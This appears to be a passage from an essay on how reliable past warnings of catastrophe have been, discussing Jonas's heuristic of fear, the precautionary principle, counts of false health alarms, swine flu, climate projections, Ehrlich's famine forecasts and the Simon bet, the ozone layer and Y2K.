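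Several such advisers are worse than one, because their agreement looks like evidence. A queen who knows how often the volcano erupts should begin the year 99.9% sure that it will stay quiet. Suppose two advisers tell her it will stay quiet, and she believes that each examined the volcano separately and is ten times more likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. Her odds of safety rise from 999 to 1 to 99,900 to 1, which makes her about 99.999% sure. If both advisers merely consulted the rock, she should have stayed at 99.9%, and she now underestimates the danger by a factor of a hundred. If many people warned of an eruption but had all relied on the same alarming book, she would overestimate the danger in the same way.

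The story is consistent with much of the presumption. The volcano erupts only once in a thousand years, so a low starting probability is correct. Alexander even recommends a similar rule to ordinary people who are often tempted by ridiculous-sounding ideas. He objects when experts who are supposed to find the exceptions use the rule to decide what to ignore, then pass it off as the result of an investigation.

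He also assumes that the honest experts have some skill at foreseeing catastrophe. Someone who thinks that people who warn of catastrophe have no such skill can accept everything in the story and still ignore them.

### Jonas and the priority of doom

The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted to reverse the presumption, at least where the future of humanity was at stake. The practical rule in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (German 1979, English 1984) is "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss", as quoted in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014).

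Jonas based this rule on the argument that modern technology has for the first time given people the power to wipe out humanity, while their ability to predict the results of their actions has not kept up. The rule rests on his axiom that no action may ever gamble with the existence or the "essence" of humanity as a whole. He weighed the risk of extinction, which is irreversible, against only the loss of improvements, which people can manage without. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, a review of his book, describes him as opposing the belief that humanity's lot must improve no matter what.

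Jonas thought that fear could help. People fear nuclear war without being prompted, but slow damage to people not yet born frightens hardly anyone. He therefore considered it a duty to imagine such disasters and to let the thought of them affect us. He believed this would also teach people what they value, since "We know much sooner what we do not want than what we want."

Someone could accept Jonas's rule and still expect most predictions of catastrophe to fail, because the rule is about how to act when nobody knows who is right. In effect, it puts the burden of proof on whoever offers reassurance. Jonas admitted that the ecological predictions of his day were uncertain, and he thought an imagined disaster could reveal a moral principle however unlikely it was.

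Jonas also thought it unjust to mock warners when things turn out well, because a prophecy of doom "is made to avert its coming" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). This defends warners well, but only if people heeded them.

The axiom is harder to defend. Jonas offered no proof for it, and its "never" ignores probability, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction rules out an action as firmly as a 50% chance would. Anyone who can tell a story in which an action leads to human extinction could then block it, which is the problem Krueger had in mind when he mentioned Pascal's mugging.

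In the book's political chapters, Jonas also wrote about a possible need for tyranny, and for a "dangerous game of mass deception" modelled on Plato's noble lie, to make people accept limits on consumption. Dinneen argues that Jonas meant these remarks as warnings themselves, to persuade people to change course while they still had a choice. Even so, people who suspected warners of exaggerating in a good cause would have less reason to believe them, though Jonas wanted people to give warnings more weight.

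### The weak and strong forms of precaution

According to Dinneen, scholars generally credit Jonas with the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle, although he never used the phrase. The policy is a little older than his book. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that West Germany was already basing its environmental policy on a forerunner, the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in the mid-1970s.

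The best-known weak form of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Anyone who has bought a smoke alarm accepts something like this. Sunstein accepts the weak form too, and thinks it needs stating because some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

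The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and it places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. Sunstein also passes on a list by Richard Stewart, another law professor, of four versions of the principle:

| Version | What it requires when an activity might do substantial harm |
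|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Regulators may act even though the harm is uncertain |
| Margin of safety | Regulators keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm |
| Best available technology | Operators use the safest available methods unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibitory | Operators stop unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk |

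The nonpreclusion version only removes an excuse for doing nothing, so even someone who thinks most warnings are false can accept it. The prohibitory version reverses the presumption. Once a warner describes a danger that meets some minimum standard of scientific plausibility, the activity must stop until its defenders prove the warner wrong.

### When precautions are dangerous too

Sunstein objects to the strong form because precautions carry dangers of their own. A regulator who withholds a new medicine until its safety is certain protects some patients from side effects but lets others die of the disease. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. If any possible danger to health triggers the principle, it forbids both selling the medicine and withholding it. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter version of the argument, Sunstein's objection to the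 principle is "not that it is wrong, but that it forbids all courses of action".

He thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people overlook some of the dangers. They mind losing what they have more than missing a gain, and they tend to assume that nature is harmless. They also fear whatever comes easily to mind, so they worry more about air travel than about heatwaves. Governments are selective too. Europe has been more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease.

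The objection also counts against Jonas. If giving up a technology might endanger humanity as much as using it, his axiom forbids both, and two prophecies of doom that recommend opposite courses cannot both have priority. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* reports a stronger objection from the philosopher Peterson, who argues that the precautionary principle conflicts with well-established requirements of rational choice. On this view, the principle cannot select an action and can at most guide beliefs or serve as a rule about other rules. Jonas, by contrast, wanted a rule for action that would work even when people did not know what to believe.

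The best reply comes from another legal scholar, Noah Sachs, who treats the strong form as a presumption that the other side can rebut (*Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, 2011). When a product poses a serious threat, regulation applies by default unless the firm that wants to sell it shows why it should not. Since the firm can succeed, the principle does not forbid everything. The law could even let the firm succeed by proving that the product's benefits outweigh its costs, which would count the dangers of doing without it. The United States already places a burden of this kind on makers of new drugs, and new drugs still reach patients.

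Sachs's most persuasive argument is that the burden of proof affects how much research gets done on a risk. Under the American law on toxic chemicals in 2011, the Environmental Protection Agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. The law did not require routine risk assessments, and basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in products such as cookware and toys. A manufacturer had little to gain by looking for harm, because anything it found could only help the agency's case. If the manufacturer must demonstrate safety instead, it cannot sell the product until it has done the research.

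Firms that research their own products may also distort the results. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes how the leaded petrol industry had a virtual monopoly on research into its product from 1925 until the 1970s, so it could influence the evidence regulators relied on.

Sachs rebuts the charge of paralysis, but only by narrowing the principle. He concedes that it should not govern every risk, so somebody must first decide which activities are threatening enough to need permission. If a legislature hears one warning about a pesticide and another about the crop failures that would follow a ban, favouring warners does not help it choose. It has to find out which warning has better support, as Alexander recommended.

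The reply also works only if the side with the burden of proof can meet it. A drug company can run a clinical trial, but nobody can run a trial to see whether a technology will end civilisation. Presuming the technology dangerous would then amount to a permanent ban, just as presuming the warner wrong would amount to permanent dismissal. When neither side can prove its case, the choice of who bears the burden decides the outcome.

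For the weak form, Sunstein suggests the less drastic approach of matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify disclosing the risk to the public, and still stronger evidence might justify regulation. The European Environment Agency likewise holds that timely policy needs less evidence than scientific proof does, and points out that governments took more than forty years to apply what scientists were learning about smoking and lung cancer. Research is usually the cheapest of these responses, but governments have often neglected even that. Over two decades, the European Union spent about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on studying their potential harms.

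## How often past warnings proved right

To learn how often warnings prove right, someone has to choose a set of warnings and then judge each one, and few people have tried. Two of the fullest attempts cover health and the environment, and their results seem to conflict. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University found that 13 of the 31 warnings he studied (42%) were false alarms. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 review for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that only four were real.

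### Thirty-one alarms, a generation later

Mazur wanted to know whether people could tell a true warning from a false one when they first heard it. He took his examples from Edward Lawless's 1977 book on public controversies over technology rather than picking his own. According to the grant summary on Grantome, a research funding database, he planned to re-examine more than 40 existing case studies with at least two decades of hindsight. The finished book covers 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004), a notice for his talk, mentions asbestos, X-rays, oral contraceptives, the pesticide DDT and thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects.

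He chose old cases because experts often disagree about a new hazard for years but, he thought, usually agree eventually. Scientists now broadly accept, for example, that chemicals called CFCs destroy stratospheric ozone, and research has not supported the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. He expected some critics to say that any choice between rival experts is political, and this eventual agreement was his reply.

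Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of the book of the same title. Someone who presumed all of them wrong would have been mistaken 58% of the time.

That percentage is rough. If the 31 were a random sample from a large pool of similar warnings, the 95% confidence interval for the share of true warnings in that pool would be about 41% to 74%. But they weren't a random sample, because Lawless picked disputes that had become public. His set leaves out dangers that everybody accepted at once and scares too weak to reach a newspaper, and nobody knows which of those groups is larger.

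### What the true warnings had in common

Mazur then looked for features that a newspaper reader could have noticed at the start. The most informative was the source. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. The officials and advocates must therefore have been right less than half the time, since the scientists could not have been right more than 100% of the time.

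A warning was also more likely to be true if it appeared on its own than if the news was already full of other health threats. This fits Landau-Taylor's argument about the public appetite for doom, since a weak claim about a chemical in food is more likely to be published when readers and editors are already worried about other chemicals.

Warnings that sources or journalists had pushed unusually hard were "no more or less likely to be valid" than those that received routine coverage. In these cases, it would not have helped to treat a media frenzy as a sign that a story was bogus, as people often do, or as a sign that something must be wrong, as others do. But a sample of 31 is too small to reveal a modest difference.

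Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* would have done badly on both of the useful tests. She had some scientific training, but she wrote as a journalist and citizen rather than as a researcher at an institution. Her warning also came soon after alarms over thalidomide and over cranberries treated with weedkiller. Yet it was arguably the most important case in the environmental movement's political rise, and Hansen and Tickner class DDT as a real risk. Someone who dismissed every warning from the wrong sort of source would have missed it.

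There are two further reasons to treat these hallmarks with caution. First, Mazur used the same 31 cases to look for the hallmarks and to demonstrate them, and he considered several candidates, including the biases of each warning's main backers. Some patterns will turn up by chance in such a search, and only a new set of warnings could show which ones hold. Second, the scientists may have been right more often partly because they claimed less. A laboratory that reports tumours in mice makes a narrower claim than a campaigner who says that a product is poisoning the nation.

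### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner examined warnings that somebody had already called groundless, in response to the complaint that the precautionary principle leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks.

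Much of their material came from writers who thought regulators had gone too far. Of the 88 entries in their table, 28 cite a single list, *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, published by the American Council on Science and Health. It includes the cranberry scare of 1959, DDT, hair dyes and electric blankets, along with the claim that "technology is making our world safer". If most alarms on such a list were real, the critics of regulation would have a poor record themselves.

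Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a regulatory false positive if a regulator had suspected a risk and acted against it, such as with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and scientists had come to have at least "high confidence" that the risk was absent. They took "high confidence" to mean 67% or more. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews if there were no international ones, and then journal articles.

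| Category | Cases | What put a case there | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Real risk | 28 | An actual hazard, with exposure to it | Acid rain, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted on the alarm | Vaccines and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
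| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics had overlooked another hazard | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat, the apple-growing chemical Alar |
| False positive | 4 | A regulator acted and the danger was absent | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

Hansen and Tickner did not count the warning about cured meat as a false alarm, though critics had called it one of the great unfounded scares. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing compounds in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. American regulators decided against a ban, and in 1978 they required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction.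 Within about a year nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the compounds. Hansen and Tickner reasonably call this smart management of risks.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

Swine flu did the most harm of the four warnings they accepted as false alarms. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza resembling the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. One of the soldiers died after a forced march.

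Scientists had good reasons to worry. New strains typically appeared at a low level late in one flu season and spread widely the next, and every new strain had been followed by a major epidemic. Two theories about regular cycles also seemed to support the concern. One said that big epidemics came every eleven years, although the last had been in 1968, so the next was due in 1979.

The government's Center for Disease Control recommended making enough vaccine for all 200 million Americans, at a cost of about $135 million. President Ford said, "I would rather be ahead of the curve than behind it." The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 people in the country and cost it $7 billion. Counting only the money, if the vaccine would have prevented a loss that size, the programme was worth its price if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 2%. If the vaccine would have prevented only half the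 loss, the threshold was about 4%. People could therefore support the plan without thinking a pandemic was probable.

The pandemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the centre suspended the programme over Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves. By mid-December it had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease had affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The federal government had spent over $100 million on the programme. It later faced more than 4,100 lawsuits and paid $83 million in compensation.

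Hansen and Tickner think that even in hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That seems a fair defence of making the vaccine, but a weaker one of injecting it straight away. One member of the centre's advisory committee suggested stockpiling the doses until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because he was wary of putting foreign material into 200 million people. The committee never really discussed his idea in its formal session. During a break, the centre's director and a few members decided that distribution would take too long once people began to fall ill. Their concern was reasonable, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached anyone before massive outbreaks began.

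But two studies then suggested that the virus was mild. British researchers infected six volunteers, and four developed minor symptoms. An American experiment on monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. The director later said that officials had reconsidered the programme three times, but they went ahead. At the rates seen that autumn, vaccinating the whole population would have meant roughly 1,000 to 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Stockpiling the vaccine instead would have avoided those cases while keeping some of the protection.

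### The other three false alarms

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label on it. Scientists later concluded that the cancer arose through a mechanism specific to rats, so the finding did not apply to people. Officials could not have known this at the time.

Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, destroyed a large part of the American maize harvest in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected it to return and decided in 1971 that farmers should plant more maize. The blight did return, so even this false alarm was wrong only about the size of the threat. It did much less damage, probably because the weather had changed.

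Food irradiation uses radiation to kill insects and bacteria. In 1968 American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food treated at ordinary doses was safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner could not rule out risks to the workers who operate the equipment, so they count the regulators' reluctance as a false positive only for consumers. The mistake may have done consumers little harm, since producers could also make food safer through better hygiene.

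### What the number four leaves out

Hansen and Tickner counted cases of needless regulation, a much smaller category than false alarms. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the article's authors withdrew their support for that interpretation in 2004. By then the false alarm had done harm by reducing vaccination in Britain. But health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so in Hansen and Tickner's terms it counts as an unregulated alarm rather than a false positive.

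Not all of the unregulated alarms were false, however. One of the 11 concerned the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that gave many of its users serious infections.

The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem. If all of them proved harmless, and every unregulated alarm had also been false, there would be 47 false alarms out of 88, or 53%, instead of 5%. The true figure for this set must lie between the two, and Hansen and Tickner's definition pushes their count towards the low end. They require strong evidence of safety before they call an alarm false, and such evidence is very hard to produce. They mention that the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. In effect, their definition puts the burden of proof on the critic of a warning, since a case that nobody can settle is not counted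 as a false alarm.

The cases classified as real risks are open to dispute too. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, had published an earlier version of the count, with the same four false positives. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives* (2007). He welcomed the attempt to count but argued that its criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He objected, for instance, to treating ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately high worst-case assumptions as true values. He said such criteria might have led the researchers to miss false positives.

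Acid rain suggests another problem with the category. Sceptics had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests. A federal assessment in 1996 found damage in some highly sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the east, but no known harm to most others. Hansen and Tickner therefore class acid rain as a real risk. That is correct, but it doesn't show whether the original warnings got the scale right. A prediction that most American forests would die would be classed the same way as a prediction of the damage that occurred.

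Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort some cases differently, and published the full table so others could check. Even after these objections, I find their main point convincing that many items on the standard lists of bogus scares were not bogus. Their broader conclusion that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers goes beyond the evidence, because they never counted missed dangers. The agency's earlier volume of case studies consisted entirely of missed dangers. Its editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution and judged none of the replies suitable.

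### Two answers to different questions

Mazur's 42% and the review's 5% can both be right. Imagine a hundred health warnings in the news, of which 58 are true and 42 false. Regulators look into them and impose rules in response to 40 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones. Then 42% of the warnings are false, but only 4 of the 44 rules, or 9%, are needless. The investigation between the warning and the rule has removed most of the mistakes. (In this example it has also let 18 real dangers go unregulated.)

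If a society investigates warnings before acting on them, a high rate of false alarms does less harm than it might seem, because the society can listen to many bad warnings without acting on them. This protection depends on having someone competent to investigate.

The difference between warnings and rules explains only part of the gap. Hansen and Tickner cite Mazur's book for seven of the alleged false positives in their table, but accept none of them as a false positive. They class mercury in fish and monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, as real risks. They leave the cranberry scare undecided, although Resources describes it as a false alarm. They also leave electromagnetic fields undecided, whereas Mazur concluded that research did not support the claim about power lines and leukaemia. Mazur asked what most scientists had come to believe and had to answer yes or no, while Hansen and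 Tickner could leave cases undecided and did so with more than a third of theirs.

### Mobile phones since the review

Some of those cases should be clearer by now. Mobile phones are a good test because they have been studied so much. In 2013 most official reviews concluded that phones were probably harmless over less than ten years of use, but a few small studies had found slightly more of certain brain tumours among long-term users. Two years earlier the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified the radio waves that phones emit as "possibly carcinogenic to humans".

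Later evidence has been more reassuring. The World Health Organization commissioned a review of studies of people exposed to these waves, and Lagorio, Blettner and colleagues (2021) set out its methods in advance in *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*. The review appeared in 2024 and covered 63 papers published between 1994 and 2022. It found no association between mobile phone use and the main kinds of brain tumour, and no observable increase in risk with years of use or total call time. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, a study based on Spanish cancer registries, describes the finding as "moderate certainty" evidence that phones likely do not increase the risk of these tumours.

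*Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* disputes this and criticises the whole series of reviews that the organisation commissioned. Its most specific complaint is that a companion review of oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells, excluded about 99.5% of the relevant research. Even if that is true, it concerns effects in cells, while the cancer review looked at whether phone users developed more tumours. Research on the question continues, and in March 2026 Ziegler, Lagorio and colleagues published *Near-field and far-field exposures to radiofrequency electromagnetic fields and cancer risks*, a plan to review the existing reviews.

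Mobile phones are currently thought to be probably harmless as far as brain tumours go, and moderate certainty may well be enough to meet the review's threshold of 67%. But they would become a fifth false positive only if a regulator had also imposed some measure because of the fear. If officials only advised caution and asked for more research, the case would move from the undecided column to the unregulated alarms. This would add one false alarm in the ordinary sense but leave the number of false positives at four.

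### How past climate projections fared

In these counts, somebody had to judge whether each warning was true, and the judgment often depended on the standard used. Warnings that contain numbers are easier to judge. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with the warming that occurred.

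A climate projection can miss because scientists misunderstood how the climate responds to greenhouse gases, or because they understood that well but misjudged how much gas people would emit. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming with the change in forcing, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system.

Suppose a model projected warming of 0.3°C per decade, assuming that forcing would grow by 0.6 watts per square metre per decade. That is 0.5°C for each extra watt per square metre. If forcing grew by only 0.4 watts and the world warmed by 0.2°C, the warming forecast was 50% too high, but the model was right about how much warming each watt would produce. Judged by warming per watt, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

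The score of 14 out of 17 better shows whether climate scientists understood their subject. But someone deciding how high to build a sea wall needed to know the actual temperature, which only 10 of the 17 projections got right. People also have some choice over emissions, so a projection can miss because they partly heeded it.

This is an impressive record for warnings made decades ahead. It is far better than the record of American tornado warnings, most of which are false alarms even though forecasters issue them shortly before the expected tornado. But tornado warnings are much harder to get right, because they have to specify a small area and a short period, while a climate projection concerns an average over the whole planet and many years.

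The climate result covers only temperature, not what warming would do to harvests, cities or governments. The forecasts of climate apocalypse that Rode and Fischbeck collected were mostly about such consequences. Sceptics confuse the two records when they cite a failed prophecy of collapse to cast doubt on the temperature projections, and campaigners do the same when they cite the accuracy of those projections as evidence that civilisation will collapse.

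### The warnings that nobody has counted

No warning of human extinction has been marked true in any of these samples, and none ever could be. The closest cases, such as nuclear weapons tests, the ozone layer and global warming, were judged on whether the activity did some harm. When Hansen and Tickner list the destruction of the ozone layer as a real risk, they mean that the damage to the layer was real, and they take no position on anyone's prediction of the eventual outcome.

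For warnings about the end of civilisation, we have little more than the list of 174 failed apocalypses, most of them religious, and Landau-Taylor's history of fears that became popular. Neither is a fair sample of serious warnings. Mazur's 58% can't fill the gap, because his warners mostly alleged that a particular product caused a familiar kind of harm, such as cancer or poisoning. Those claims had a reasonable starting probability because chemicals and drugs had hurt people many times before, and there is no similar record for extinction.

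The samples also come largely from the United States and from disputes that drew public attention, and they leave out war, famine and financial crises. They give every warning the same weight, so the swine flu programme counts the same as a label on a packet of sweetener, and a real danger that killed thousands counts the same as one that damaged some trees. Anyone deciding whether to act on a warning has to consider how much harm could result as well as how often warnings prove right. None of these researchers counted the dangers that nobody warned of or the suspicions that scientists checked and dropped, so their figures cannot show how well the warners told real dangers from imaginary ones.

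Mazur's hallmarks may be more useful than his percentage, if applied carefully. The scientists in his cases were reporting ordinary research, which other laboratories could repeat with more animals or more patients. A physicist or biologist who warns of extinction may work at an equally distinguished institution, but the warning rarely comes from an experiment that others can repeat. If the argument does include such experiments, Mazur's results are a reason to take that part more seriously, but they are much weaker evidence about the remaining steps from the experiment to extinction.

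## What the failed predictions do and do not show

People who distrust warnings of catastrophe usually cite Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts and his lost bet on metal prices. Ehrlich was a biologist at Stanford (Stanford, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026). His failure is rightly well known, because he was a respected scientist who gave dates and numbers and missed by a wide margin.

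### Ehrlich's famines

Ehrlich (1968) wrote in *The Population Bomb* that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over." In the 1971 revised edition, he forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s and 1980s. He expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to die in each year of the 1970s.

Famines had often killed more than ten million people in a decade, and Ehrlich was predicting that many deaths every year. The toll has instead dropped to one or two million a decade, according to Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*. Large famines still broke out, as World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* points out, but they killed far fewer people. Hunger also kills people outside famines, and Ehrlich may have meant to include those deaths. But he wrote that nothing could prevent a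 substantial rise in the world death rate, and the rate fell.

He was right that population growth had to stop eventually. If the population kept doubling every 35 years, he wrote, there would be a hundred people on every square yard of the planet in about 900 years. But it did not follow that "the next nine years will probably tell the story", because that depended on how fast farmers could raise their yields and how soon parents would choose smaller families. Farmers in Asia and Latin America were already planting new high-yielding wheat and rice, and birth rates later fell in most poor countries, though he had seen "no sign" of such a change. Landau-Taylor considers this step from "possible in principle" to "happening soon" the weak point of such warnings.

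Ehrlich wrote that the famine deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so his forecast was wrong even if people prevented the famine by heeding him. Acting on his warning could also have done harm, since he wanted population control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail".

### The bet on five metals

When a material becomes scarce and expensive, people use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle. The economist Julian Simon believed that these responses tend to end the shortage and leave the price lower than before. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to choose some raw materials and bet on their prices.

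Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men staked $200 on each. If the basket cost more in September 1990 than in September 1980, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would pay Simon. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent a cheque for $576.07. The basket's real price had fallen by 36%. (Consumer prices had risen by nearly 60%, so 36% of $1,000 in 1980 money is roughly $570 in 1990 money.)

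The environmental scientist Donella Meadows recorded Ehrlich as saying, "The bet doesn't mean anything." He compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is going well as he passes the tenth floor. Ehrlich still thought the metals would "eventually" become more expensive, a forecast that no observation could contradict.

In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) worked out who would have won the bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won most of them, and the decade he actually bet on was among the 15 worst for him. In a reply, Pooley and Tupy divided the cost of the metals by a blue-collar worker's hourly pay to get prices in hours of work. Human Progress' *Luck or Insight?* reports that, by this measure, Simon would have won slightly more than half the time, and more often when they left out years in which the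 United States was at war.

| Replay | What it compared | More frequent winner |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 98 ten-year periods, inflation-adjusted prices | Ehrlich, 61.2% |
| Kiel and colleagues | 83 twenty-five-year periods, inflation-adjusted prices | Ehrlich, 59.0% |
| Our World in Data | Each metal in each decade since 1900, inflation-adjusted prices | About even |
| Human Progress | 110 ten-year periods, prices in hours of work | Simon, 54.2% |
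| Human Progress | 73 ten-year periods after removing war years, prices in hours of work | Simon, 69.9% |

The two replays by Kiel and colleagues are closest to the bet the men made, but their percentages look more precise than they are. The period from 1900 to 1910, for example, shares nine of its ten years with the next, so the 98 periods contain little more than ten separate decades. Someone who was guessing could easily win six decades in ten.

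Pooley and Tupy measure prices in hours of work, which is a good way to measure what people can afford. But wages rise when workers become more productive at anything, so a metal can take fewer hours of work to buy while becoming more expensive compared with other goods. Removing the war years is also hard to justify, because the original contract cancelled the bet only if the United States was at war on one particular day in September 1990.

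Choosing the metals also involved some skill. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) analysed the bet as an investment, using what each man could have known in 1980, and concluded that with a careful choice of metals Ehrlich should win more often than not.

One decade of metal prices is therefore weak evidence about whether the world is running out of metal. Suppose the basket would fall in price in half of all decades if metals were not becoming scarcer, and in a quarter of them if they were. The fall in the 1980s then favours Simon by two to one, which would hardly change the mind of someone who had good reasons to believe Ehrlich. The longer record is stronger evidence for Simon. Inflation-adjusted prices have shown little trend since 1900, although annual production has grown 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel.

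In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon 15 new bets on the following decade, and he refused them all. *Care to Wager Again?* (Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak, 2021) works out who would have won. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in *Truth Serum*, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call.

The result is less decisive than it looks because some of the bets heavily favored one side. One was that fertile cropland per person would fall, which was nearly certain because the population was growing. Simon complained that this was like betting on the condition of the track when he had predicted that the athletes would run faster. He wanted to bet on measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply, and he would have won on almost all the measures he proposed, with skin cancer an exception.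 Caplan also notes how mild Ehrlich's claims became once money was at stake.

Ehrlich was often right that people were using up or damaging something, but wrong about how this would affect them. The bet discredited his forecast of metal prices, and the absence of the famines he predicted discredited his far more important forecast about food. These failures are good reasons to distrust others who predict catastrophe by extrapolating one trend and assuming that nobody will respond to it. They are weaker evidence against people who reason differently, and they cannot show that growth has no limits.

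### Disasters averted and disasters that were never coming

A self-defeating warning fails to come true because people acted on it. Jonas had such warnings in mind when he defended prophets of doom against mockery. But anyone who predicted a disaster that did not happen can claim to have prevented it, so the claim needs evidence.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict CFCs and later phased out nearly all production of them. How do we know that the ozone layer would have been seriously damaged without these restrictions?

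No one can compare countries that gave up CFCs with countries that kept them, because all countries share one ozone layer. But scientists had already observed the damage before the restrictions took effect. In 1985 British researchers reported a steep fall in springtime ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 research aircraft found that ozone there was lowest where reactive chlorine was highest. After CFC production fell, atmospheric chlorine declined and the ozone layer began to recover. If the ozone layer had recovered while chlorine was still rising, sceptics would have had a strong case.

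Estimates of how bad ozone depletion would have become rely on models. Scientists led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing, and found that about two thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. That would have been very serious, but it is not a forecast of human extinction. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post about replies to sceptics of AI risk, includes a list by Will Petillo that treats ozone depletion as an actual threat to human existence. The evidence that a disaster was averted is excellent, but it does not support that claim.

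The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. Some people predicted that power, banking and transport would fail. Common estimates put government and company spending on repairs at several hundred billion dollars, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared far less for the Y2K bug than the United States or Britain did, and many small businesses did almost nothing, yet they had few serious failures either. Suppose an unprepared country had a 20% chance of escaping serious trouble if the danger was as great as the loudest warners claimed, and a 90% chance if the danger was slight. Its escape would then be evidence that the danger was slight, by a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If a second country escaped independently, the combined ratio would be about 20 to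 1.

But unprepared countries benefited from the work of prepared ones. They used much of the same software, and the suppliers had already repaired some of it for their other customers. Some of these countries also relied less on computers, so their escape doesn't show that the United States would have been fine if it had done nothing.

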